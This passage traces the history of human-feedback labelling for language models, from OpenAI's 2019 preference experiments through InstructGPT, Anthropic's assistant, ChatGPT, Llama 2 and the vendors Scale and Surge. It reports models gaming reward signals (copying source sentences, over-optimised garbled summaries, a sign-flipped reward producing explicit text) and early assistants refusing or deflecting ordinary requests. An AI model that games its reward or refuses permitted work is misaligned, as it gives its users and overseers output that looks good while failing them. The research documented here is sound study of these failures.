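On the style tasks, labellers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for vividness. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement.

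Training the model to summarise took up to 60,000 comparisons. The team tested it on news articles and on posts from the discussion site Reddit, where users often end a post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The results looked almost too good, with labellers preferring the model's summary to the human-written one for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts.

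The model had become what the team called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. It chose which sentences to take, and usually skipped openings such as "hi" or "okay". But labellers slightly preferred the even simpler method of copying the first three sentences of the text.

Copying had one advantage, which was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 29 of the model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate. A version trained only to imitate human summaries produced just 19 accurate news summaries and 8 accurate Reddit summaries, because it paraphrased badly and mixed up names. The researchers had told labellers to mark down inaccuracy and had said nothing about copying, so a model that copied was partly doing what they asked.

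Labellers rejected the human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) attributes this to labellers wanting to finish quickly, since checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful. The reward model then learned from their choices to favour copied sentences.

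Scale checked the freelancers' work. A few trusted labellers learned the task from written instructions and about 100 examples that the researchers had labelled. When several of them agreed on an item, Scale used it as a "gold task" to test the freelancers, and removed those who did badly. Scale couldn't catch a shortcut this way if the trusted labellers took it too. All the gold tasks also came from the original model, so they became easier to spot as the new model's writing changed.

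Speed made checking even harder. The team wanted labels on the model's latest outputs throughout training, and Scale typically returned them within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that worker's choices might already have been used to train the reward model.

A coding error showed how closely the model followed its labels. While rewriting the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training pushed the model toward the lowest scores. The same bug reversed the drift penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord that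 workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

### A closer relationship with labellers

For their next project, Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on Reddit summaries and changed how they worked with labellers. They hired about 80 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. The team paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to hurry. The labellers worked on the team's own website. The team also replaced constant, rapid labelling with large batches, and retrained the models between batches.

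The researchers started by making many comparisons themselves. Next they hired a few labellers, discussed disagreements with them, and then wrote instructions for the larger group. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style.

New labellers went through paid training, during which the website sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep labellers who were too slow or disagreed with them too often. In the real work, labellers first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they thought it meant, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours, or discuss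 disagreements with a researcher on a video call.

Comparing summaries was still hard. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 worried about breaking down while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. She was also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

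The table compares agreement on Reddit summaries in the two projects. Labellers picked the best of four summaries in 2019 and the better of two in 2020, so chance agreement was 25% and 50%. Kappa corrects for this difference.

| Who agreed with whom | 2019 | Kappa | 2020 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
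| Two labellers | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. In the 2019 project, labellers agreed with researchers only a little more often than chance, but in the later one they did so about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The 2019 labellers also seemed to agree with each other more than with researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

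The comparison is rough, because the summaries came from different models. The 77% also comes from a subset that researchers had labelled heavily, while the team's estimate for all the training data was 73%. The gain is still large, and better pay arrangements, training and contact with the researchers probably explain much of it. The team changed all of these together, so the study can't show which mattered most.

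Taking the majority vote of three labellers would also have raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% for a single labeller to 77% on the same data. The team still collected only one label for most comparisons so that it could cover more summaries. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model, and in general discarding doubtful labels made it worse. Once labellers had been selected and trained, even their weaker labels apparently carried some information.

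### Results against human-written summaries

The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. The larger of the two final models, with 6.7 billion adjustable numbers, beat the Reddit authors' own summaries about 70% of the time. The smaller one, with 1.3 billion, won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries won 43%. Part of the gain came from labellers' preference for longer summaries, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time after a statistical correction for length.

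The 70% win rate is better evidence than the previous year's 96%, because it comes from labellers who largely shared the researchers' idea of a good summary. The new model also copied slightly less from the posts than one trained by imitation. All its human comparisons concerned Reddit posts, but it also wrote good summaries of news articles, which suggests that it had learned something that applied beyond Reddit.

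Labellers gave the larger model's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit authors' own. But the Reddit authors had written theirs quickly for a forum, and OpenAI said its models had probably not reached human level.

The study also did not settle whether money is better spent on comparisons or on demonstrations. Collecting the data took labellers thousands of hours. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to spend as much on having people write excellent summaries, so they did not test how well a model would do if trained to imitate such summaries.

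### Over-optimisation

The reward models had learned a good deal about summaries, but they also made mistakes. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original above the altered version about 97% of the time. On posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the smaller model usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added to the end. More than half of the training posts came from a forum about relationships, where that question would often have been appropriate.

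To see what happens when a language model exploits such errors, the team trained several models against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different drift penalty. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the team weakened the penalty, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less and less, an effect known as over-optimisation. Eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

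The most extreme model had a KL divergence of 250 from the original, compared with 14 for the larger final model. Given a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to take up gymnastics, it began: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It used the same template for posts about a landlord who hadn't repaired a fridge and a roommate who was pocketing rent, usually ending with a plea for help. The summaries still conveyed roughly what the posts were about. But labellers could hardly have judged any text like this before, so the reward model had little basis for scoring it.

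Using a fixed rule instead of a learned reward model would not have avoided the problem. In another test, the researchers had a model write many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest, either on ROUGE, a rule-based metric, or on a reward model. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by the reward model, and its best results were considerably worse.

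Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. OpenAI found that the best summaries had predicted scores about as high as the top 1% of the human-written ones. Pushing for higher scores made the summaries worse, so the practical answer was to stop early.

These experiments left open whose judgement the reward model should predict. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues treated their own choices as the standard and trained labellers to match them. They thought this would probably be wrong for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, and proposed hiring labellers from the groups that the technology would affect. Of the 21 labellers on the project who answered an optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. The question soon became more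 important when OpenAI built InstructGPT, a model meant to follow almost any written instruction.

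## InstructGPT and the labellers behind the first chat assistants, 2021 to 2022

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default language model for customers of its API. The previous default, GPT-3, predicted the next word of a web page, and customers had to word their prompts carefully to get it to do anything else. In an example picked to show the difference, OpenAI's researchers asked both models in French for a story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

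OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the release of InstructGPT as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. That research aims to make models act as people intend. In March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explained in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how they had extended training with human feedback from summaries to almost any written request. The models customers used were trained on the same human labels, but by a slightly different method.

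### The 40 contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a different group from the workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text for the company. Customers' prompts could touch on sex, violence or politics, so candidates took a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also replied to a few sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored the replies from 1 to 7.

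Finally, candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used these answers to look for a team with a wide range of knowledge. The rough pass marks were a writing score of 6 and 75% agreement with the researchers, which favoured people who already judged answers much as the researchers did. The final choice was subjective.

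Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The others came from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair. However, their answers went to their employer, though anonymously, and more than half the team didn't reply.

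OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* puts the human feedback for InstructGPT at about 20,000 hours. That would average 500 hours each if 40 people did all of it. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

### Three sets of prompts

OpenAI needed instructions to train on, but customers rarely sent GPT-3 any, so labellers wrote the first ones. Some were plain requests, some came with several worked examples, and some were based on what people on the API's waiting list had said they wanted to do. Labellers then wrote answers to them, and in January 2021 OpenAI released an early model trained on these demonstrations.

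After that, customers supplied most of the prompts by typing them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI warned them in a notice that it might train on what they wrote. The team took no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer, and labellers removed personal details. Nearly half the prompts were requests to generate text, such as an advertisement or a story, and only 8% were chat. At least 96% were in English.

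The table shows the prompts used for training.

| Dataset | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first figure overstates how many tasks the labellers invented, because the team made several training items from one instruction by swapping its worked examples. The answers were short. Half the answers to labellers' prompts were no more than 18 tokens long, and half the answers to customers' prompts were no more than 39. Multiplying the average lengths by the number of answers gives about 620,000 tokens, or roughly five novels, including some answers that the team kept back for checking.

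GPT-3 could hardly have learned to write English from so little text. OpenAI suggested thinking of the process as one that "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

### Ranking several answers at once

For the second dataset, a labeller read each answer to a prompt, gave it a score from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes for faults such as ignoring the instruction or giving harmful advice. The labeller then put all the answers in order, with ties allowed. A ranking contains a comparison for every possible pair:

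number of comparisons = K × (K − 1) / 2

Here K is the number of answers. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, labellers only picked the best of four, which showed that one answer beat the other three but not how those three compared.

The extra comparisons are less informative than they look, since one person made all of them about one prompt. They also repeat the same answers, as each answer ranked among nine appears in eight comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model was trained on the same answers repeatedly and fit the training examples too closely to score new ones well. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together, which also took less computation because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

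The rest of the training followed the earlier work on summaries, with a reward model and a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained on demonstrations. The new models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, so the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. This reversed much of the decline without making labellers like the answers less.

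### What the instructions asked for

OpenAI wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but these aims can conflict. When labellers ranked answers for training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

Ouyang and colleagues left this order out of the training because a model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and they had not worked out which. The right refusals depend on where a customer uses the model, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

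The evaluation instructions explained each aim with examples. A helpful answer should address the question the user meant to ask, avoid rambling, and not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should say that she didn't, not that the reason is unclear. Labellers could rank an answer higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the subject was not high-stakes, such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

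Because its training put helpfulness first, InstructGPT usually did as it was told even when the result could cause harm. When the researchers asked for toxic text, it produced text much more toxic than GPT-3's. Scale, which sells human feedback, commented in a write-up of a talk by Ouyang that making the model less harmful would probably take more of that feedback.

The researchers also suspected that InstructGPT hedged so much partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model knows. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. It then listed the factors involved, including the cannonball's density, before mentioning that the pumpkin might break.

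### A small model preferred to a large one

InstructGPT came in three sizes. Labellers preferred answers from the smallest, which had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to answers from the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3 85% of the time.

A better prompt closed some of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions when placed before a request. Even with the best text they found, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. Training on demonstrations alone worked better than prompting, and adding the reward model worked best.

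The small model was better than GPT-3 at doing what the prompt asked, which is what labellers were judging. Its win doesn't mean that it knew more. Most of the test prompts came from people already using an early InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

The team found that on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising an article, 41% of GPT-3's answers contained invented facts, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's. The March paper reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only that InstructGPT gave such answers "more often".

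In Scale AI's anniversary post, *Ten Years of Scale*, Droege (2026) calls InstructGPT the first language model that could reliably follow instructions, but InstructGPT's own researchers listed failing to follow instructions among its remaining faults. It also tended to accept false premises. For example, when the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

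### Whose preferences the model learned

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's researchers had agreed on summaries in 2020. To test whether the model had learned only the preferences of these 40 people, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who took no screening test and produced no training data. The second group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did.

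In another test, the team divided the training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups each, leaving out a different one each time. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time, so the preferences weren't peculiar to individuals. But the second set of labellers came from the same vendors as the first, and neither test shows what people outside this labour market would have preferred.

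Ouyang and colleagues devoted a section of the paper to the question "Who are we aligning to?" They answered that the model had learned from labellers who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, paid to follow someone else's instructions. The researchers had written those instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so the model had also learned the researchers' preferences.

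Customers also had an influence, because they chose what to ask. For most of the project, OpenAI picked them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards people in the company's networks. Customers' goals may also differ from the interests of the people who use their products. A company might want text that keeps users on its site as long as possible, and labellers couldn't see where an answer would be used.

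To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled only once. The data therefore rarely showed where labellers disagreed, which would have helped identify questions on which no single model could satisfy everyone. The researchers doubted that the average preference was always the right target. They suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, the views of labellers from that group might deserve more weight. They also proposed models that different groups could adjust to their own values, but noted that such a model would still affect people outside the group using it.

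### Anthropic's open-ended conversations

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, collected its data much more loosely. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers chatted about anything they liked with a model that had 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). After each message, the worker chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

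The workers were mostly Americans on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification. Early on, about 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations and kept those who wrote well and varied their topics, expecting them to judge answers well too. The regular team eventually had about 30 people, half of them from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned money by the task rather than by the hour, so they worked faster and supplied most of the comparisons.

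Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks. But they gave some written guidance, including a rule against rewarding an assistant that posed as a person. Their example of a misleading and dishonest reply was about introducing a new dog to a cat, and in it the assistant mentioned its family's five pets and a son called Cody who it said was the real expert.

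In a later message, the researchers suggested that workers ask the model whether it had a family and encourage it to admit that it was an AI. The guidelines did call for it to be friendly, and as helpful as a friend or an expert. In this project, at least, labellers were supposed to reward warmth but not pretending to be human.

Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. If chance agreement was 50%, that is a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.54 between researchers and labellers in OpenAI's 2020 summary project. Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 comparisons were not typical of the rest, but still called the agreement poor. They had told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but workers often preferred replies with broken web links, even though they could have checked the links with a click.

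The reward model learned the same weakness. In one test, researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to try Google. The other was a fluent explanation that gave the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the second much higher.

Despite the noisy labels, the training worked. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose model conversations, removed the writers' final replies, and had the assistant write its own. Workers preferred the assistant's reply to the writer's 56% of the time. The researchers warned that many of the questions were easy, and that a skilled human assistant would probably be far more useful.

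Anthropic began with a model trained to behave as though it had been shown a few sample dialogues, and then relied on comparisons between replies. Unlike OpenAI, it did not train its assistant on a large set of paid demonstrations, and it used the professional writers' replies only as a benchmark. An assistant could therefore match hired writers, at least on easy questions and in these workers' judgement, without first imitating thousands of answers by paid labellers.

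### Separate data for helpfulness and harm

Anthropic also differed from OpenAI in collecting separate data on harm. In some conversations, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others, known as red-teaming, they looked for the assistant's weaknesses by trying to make it say something offensive or help with a crime, and chose the more harmful of its two replies. In training, Anthropic treated the less harmful reply as the better one. The final data contained about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

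Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on data for only one of these aims did much worse than chance at picking the better reply by the other. Larger models trained on both kinds of data did better, apparently because they could distinguish between the two kinds of request.

Having labellers choose the worse reply turned out to produce poor training data. Each choice steered the conversation towards harm, so the data contained many bad replies and few examples of handling a dangerous request well. A model could score highly just by refusing. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure.

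The researchers would have preferred what they called a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it. As a partial remedy, they used more prompts from the helpfulness data during reinforcement learning. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply even while trying to provoke a bad one, although this had confused some workers in an early trial.

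### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and it had a million users within five days. It was based on a newer model from the GPT-3.5 series. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT but had collected the data slightly differently.

People OpenAI called AI trainers wrote the demonstrations as whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see a model's suggestions while writing replies, so the demonstrations were not purely human writing. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogues and mixed it in, so ChatGPT also learned from the work of the contractors who had labelled that data.

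For the comparisons, trainers talked to the chatbot. OpenAI picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. It then trained a reward model on the rankings, used the reward model to improve the chatbot, and repeated the process several times. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many trainers there were, who employed them or what instructions they received.

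OpenAI attributed some of ChatGPT's faults to the way people had trained it. The chatbot was often wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Demonstrations could also mislead it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned rather than what the trainer knows. For example, if a trainer writes down a date that the model never learned, the demonstration teaches it to state dates confidently even when it lacks the information.

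## How the vendors moved from cars to chatbots, 2022 to 2024

On 26 October 2022, five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the self-driving company Argo AI announced that it was closing. It had more than 2,000 workers. Ford and Volkswagen each owned 39% of it, according to Quartz's *Ford and Volkswagen hit reverse gear*, and it had been worth $7.5 billion in 2020.

*Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022) reported that Ford expected to wait more than five years for any return on fully self-driving cars. Ford decided to spend the money on driver assistance, which could go on sale sooner. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that the industry had put an estimated $100 billion or more into cars that need no human driver within set limits. Farley added that no one had a profitable business at scale, according to Covering Companies'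 *Ford moves ahead with aggressive electric vehicle goals* (2022). Shares in another developer, Aurora, had lost about 80% of their value that year. Uber and Lyft, both Scale customers in 2019, had already given up their own self-driving units.

These companies also spent less on labelling, which was part of their research budgets. Jan-Erik Asplund of Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, describes a decline in orders for driving labels in 2022 and 2023. Scale charged by the amount of data it labelled, so a customer that sent less data immediately paid less.

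In 2019, according to Turing Post, a commenter on the forum Hacker News predicted that the self-driving bubble would burst and leave Scale labelling ordinary images, which any competitor could do. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, replied that cars would need labels for a very long time, and that robots, automated checkouts and language software would need them too.

### Scale's layoffs and the demand from chatbot developers

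Scale kept growing in 2022 despite the fall in driving work. Asplund estimates that Scale's revenue rose by 61% that year to about $290 million. By then Scale had other customers, including the delivery company DoorDash and the US Department of Defense.

In January 2023 Wang announced in Scale AI's *Company update* that the company was cutting 20% of its staff. SiliconANGLE's *AI unicorn ScaleAI, valued at $7.3 billion, lays off 20%* (2023) reported that he blamed the economy and a hiring spree in 2021 and early 2022. The trouble in self-driving cars was therefore at most part of the cause. VentureBeat's *AI may be red hot but Scale AI layoffs send shivers* puts the staff at 700, which would mean about 140 jobs were cut. The timing surprised people because Microsoft was reportedly discussing a $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

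Asplund thought that language models would make things worse for Scale. A business that wanted software to sort customer complaints, for example, once had to buy thousands of labelled complaints, but could now adapt a general model from OpenAI with a handful of examples. The prediction was reasonable for Scale's existing customers, but it left out the companies that were building the general models and needed people to write and compare answers. Demand from these companies made Scale's business "explode" in 2023, according to a later company profile by Sacra.

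Press reports put Scale's 2024 revenue at about $870 million, three times Asplund's estimate for 2022. The comparison is rough because Scale is a private company and the earlier figure is an outsider's estimate. Both figures also include defence and other work, so they don't show how much of the growth came from chatbots. Scale raised $325 million at a valuation of $7.3 billion in April 2021, according to Fortune (2024). In May 2024 it raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $14 billion, and the new investors included Amazon and Meta.

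Scale ran the language work through a new platform, Outlier, and kept Remotasks for images and driving data. Remotasks closed in several countries in 2024 and was the smaller of the two by late that year. Outlier's general manager said in Fast Company Middle East's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training* that the platform had paid tens of thousands of freelancers hundreds of millions of dollars in roughly a year. Scale's customers by then included OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Character.ai.

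Scale cut another 14% of its staff in July 2025, weeks after Meta bought a large stake in it, and said it had expanded its generative AI work too quickly, GovTech reported.

### Surge AI

Cai (2023) wrote in *Mobilizing AI's Infantry*, a Forbes profile of Wang, that Scale was ready to profit from the AI boom unless someone else could do the work better or more cheaply. Scale's main rival turned out to be Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020.

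Surge worked with language from the start. Before chatbots became popular, its labellers mostly judged search results, recommendations and posts that might break a website's rules. Deciding whether a search result answers someone's question is much closer to judging a chatbot's answer than drawing boxes around cars is. Surge also worked on early OpenAI projects, including GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that developers later used as a standard test. It recruits many of its labellers through a site called DataAnnotation.

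According to press reports, Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, more than Scale. It had about 110 employees in 2025 and had taken no outside investment by the middle of that year. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Scale's long experience with lidar evidently gave it no decisive advantage in labelling data for chatbots.

### How the work changed

| | Labelling driving data | Labelling chatbot answers |
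|---|---|---|
| What the labeller judges | Where an object is, how big it is and what class it belongs to | Which answer is better for the user, and why |
| Skills | Close attention, knowledge of the labelling rules, use of 3D software | Good reading and writing, and often knowledge of a subject |
| Time | Seconds for a box; from minutes to a couple of hours for a full scene | Minutes for a comparison; longer to check facts or write an answer |
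| How a reviewer finds mistakes | Looks at whether the box fits, or measures its overlap with a trusted box | Reads both answers, checks the facts and repeats the judgement |
| Recruitment | Large pools of freelancers, mostly outside the US in the case of Remotasks | Tests of writing and judgement, and advertisements for particular languages and subjects |

Scale's field chief technology officer, Vijay Karunamurthy, told Fast Company Middle East that the data pipelines the company had built for cars ended up powering much of generative AI. He was speaking for the company, but much of that software would work for either job, because a platform has to test workers, hand out tasks and check the results whether the task is drawing a box or writing a paragraph. Pre-labelling also carried over, since labellers could correct sentences written by a model as they had corrected boxes drawn by one.

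Some of the savings from labelling car data did not carry over to chatbots. Software can fill in the boxes around a car between two labelled frames, but it can't use judgements about two conversations to work out the judgement for a third.

Chatbot labels also go out of date as the model improves, whereas a box around a bus stays correct however good the detector becomes. A comparison between two clumsy answers is little help in choosing between two good ones, so the developer has to keep buying new comparisons, which is good for vendors.

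Cheating became a bigger problem too. A customer loses nothing if a labeller uses software to draw a box that fits, but a labeller who asks ChatGPT to write an answer is selling the customer another model's writing as a person's. Scale said in 2024 that it was taking steps against this and against people who lied about their identity.

The chatbot work needed people with different skills. Outlier advertised for speakers of languages including Norwegian and Farsi, and for people who knew about nuclear physics, law, music or "self help". One contributor, Gabriela Sanders, who had helped struggling children in an elementary school, spent about 40 hours a week training models and compared it to working with students.

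### A chatbot task from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to get better at practical questions that involve arithmetic. The labeller's instructions are to write a realistic request with at least two conditions.

The labeller writes that a cake recipe uses 3 eggs and 180 grams each of flour, butter and sugar, and fills a round tin 20 centimetres across. The labeller then asks for an answer, in under 100 words, giving the quantities needed to fill a rectangular tin of 20 by 30 centimetres to the same depth.

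Two versions of the model each write an answer. Answer A multiplies every quantity by 1.9, which gives 342 grams of butter and of each dry ingredient, and 5.7 eggs. Answer B is friendlier and easier to follow. It points out that the new tin is one and a half times as long, and recommends 5 eggs and 270 grams of each other ingredient.

Answer A is right, although Answer B looks better before the labeller checks it. The round tin has an area of 3.14 × 10 × 10 = 314 square centimetres and the rectangular one 20 × 30 = 600, so the recipe needs to be about 1.9 times as big. Answer B does not account for the first tin being round, so its cake would be about a fifth too shallow. The 5.7 eggs in Answer A would have to be rounded to a whole number.

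The labeller rates both answers from 1 to 5 on several scales.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the request | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 1 |
| Ease of use | 2 | 5 |
| Overall | 4 | 2 |

Next, the labeller has to say how much better the preferred answer is. "Significantly better" seems too strong because of the eggs, so the labeller chooses "better" and writes a short justification: A compares the areas of the tins correctly, while B compares only their lengths.

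The labeller then rewrites answer A to recommend doubling the recipe, to 6 eggs and 360 grams of everything else, and to mention that the cake will be about 5% deeper than before. This departs slightly from one of the user's conditions so that the recipe can use whole eggs.

Finally, a reviewer repeats the arithmetic and reads the justification. The reviewer agrees with the choice but objects to the 5 that the labeller gave answer B for following the request. The labeller had considered only the word limit, but the user also asked for the same depth, and B's cake would be too shallow. The instructions don't cover whether one mistake should count on two scales, so the reviewer sends that question to the project's managers and approves the rest.

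The developer can train a reward model on the choice between A and B, use the rewritten answer as a demonstration, and give the request to later versions of the model. The justification mainly helps the reviewer see whether the labeller had a good reason or guessed.

### What Meta bought for Llama 2

Most developers say little about the labels they buy. Meta said more in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on a family of language models it released for download.

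Meta began with public collections of demonstrations, but many of the examples were poor or too similar. The model improved when the team replaced millions of them with a few thousand better ones from its vendors' labellers. The team stopped collecting these after 27,540 examples. On risky requests, Meta told the writers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, whereas OpenAI had put helpfulness first when it collected rankings to train InstructGPT.

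To check the quality, the researchers compared 180 of the human answers with answers from the model trained on them. To their surprise, the model's answers were often about as good, so they decided to have the labellers spend more time comparing answers and less time writing them.

Labellers had to pass four tests before they could work on the project:

- a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style
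- 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking and writing answers, with at least 80% agreement with Meta's criteria
- 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, where candidates had to match the team's preferences on more than 26
- written answers to at least six prompts, which the team graded by hand

As at OpenAI, these tests favoured people who already shared the researchers' taste. Content managers then reviewed the written answers, corrected small mistakes themselves, and sent back with feedback any that needed major changes.

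Meta also found that data from different vendors and platforms could produce models of "markedly different" quality, though it did not say which vendors were better or by how much. Such differences give large buyers a reason to do their own checks on the data, even when a vendor has already checked it.

### More than a million comparisons

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, almost nine times as many as Anthropic had used for its assistant a year earlier. The 14 weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, because more labellers joined and the existing ones became faster.

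The average answer was 234 tokens long, or roughly 175 words. At four words a second, a labeller would need nearly an hour and a half to read the answers in 60 comparisons. Reading all the answers once would take about 35,000 hours, not counting time spent checking facts or writing prompts. That compares with about 20,000 hours for all of InstructGPT's human feedback.

In each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model. Meta collected new comparisons every week so that the reward model kept up with changes in the language model's writing. It asked labellers for simple prompts at first and harder ones later.

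As the answers improved, choosing between them became harder. Labellers marked each preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta was buying many more labels, but the share marked "negligibly better" rose sharply over the 14 weeks.

Meta used these four grades in training the reward model. It changed the usual formula for the loss by subtracting a margin from the gap between the two answers' scores:

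loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − margin)))

In one version, the margin was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for any other rating. Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2, a gap of 1. With no margin, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller called the chosen answer significantly better, the margin of 1 cancels the gap and the loss rises to −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the labeller's preference was strong.

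In a test on helpfulness, this margin only slightly raised the share of choices the reward model predicted correctly, from 62.5% to 63.0%. The grades were more useful for showing where the reward model was reliable. The final helpfulness model correctly predicted 80.7% of the choices labellers had called significantly better, but only 54.7% of those in the lowest group, compared with 50% for guessing.

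Accuracy was still rising as Meta added data, and the researchers concluded that more labels would improve it further. This conclusion from a customer gave vendors a strong argument for selling more labels.

### What changed with Llama 3

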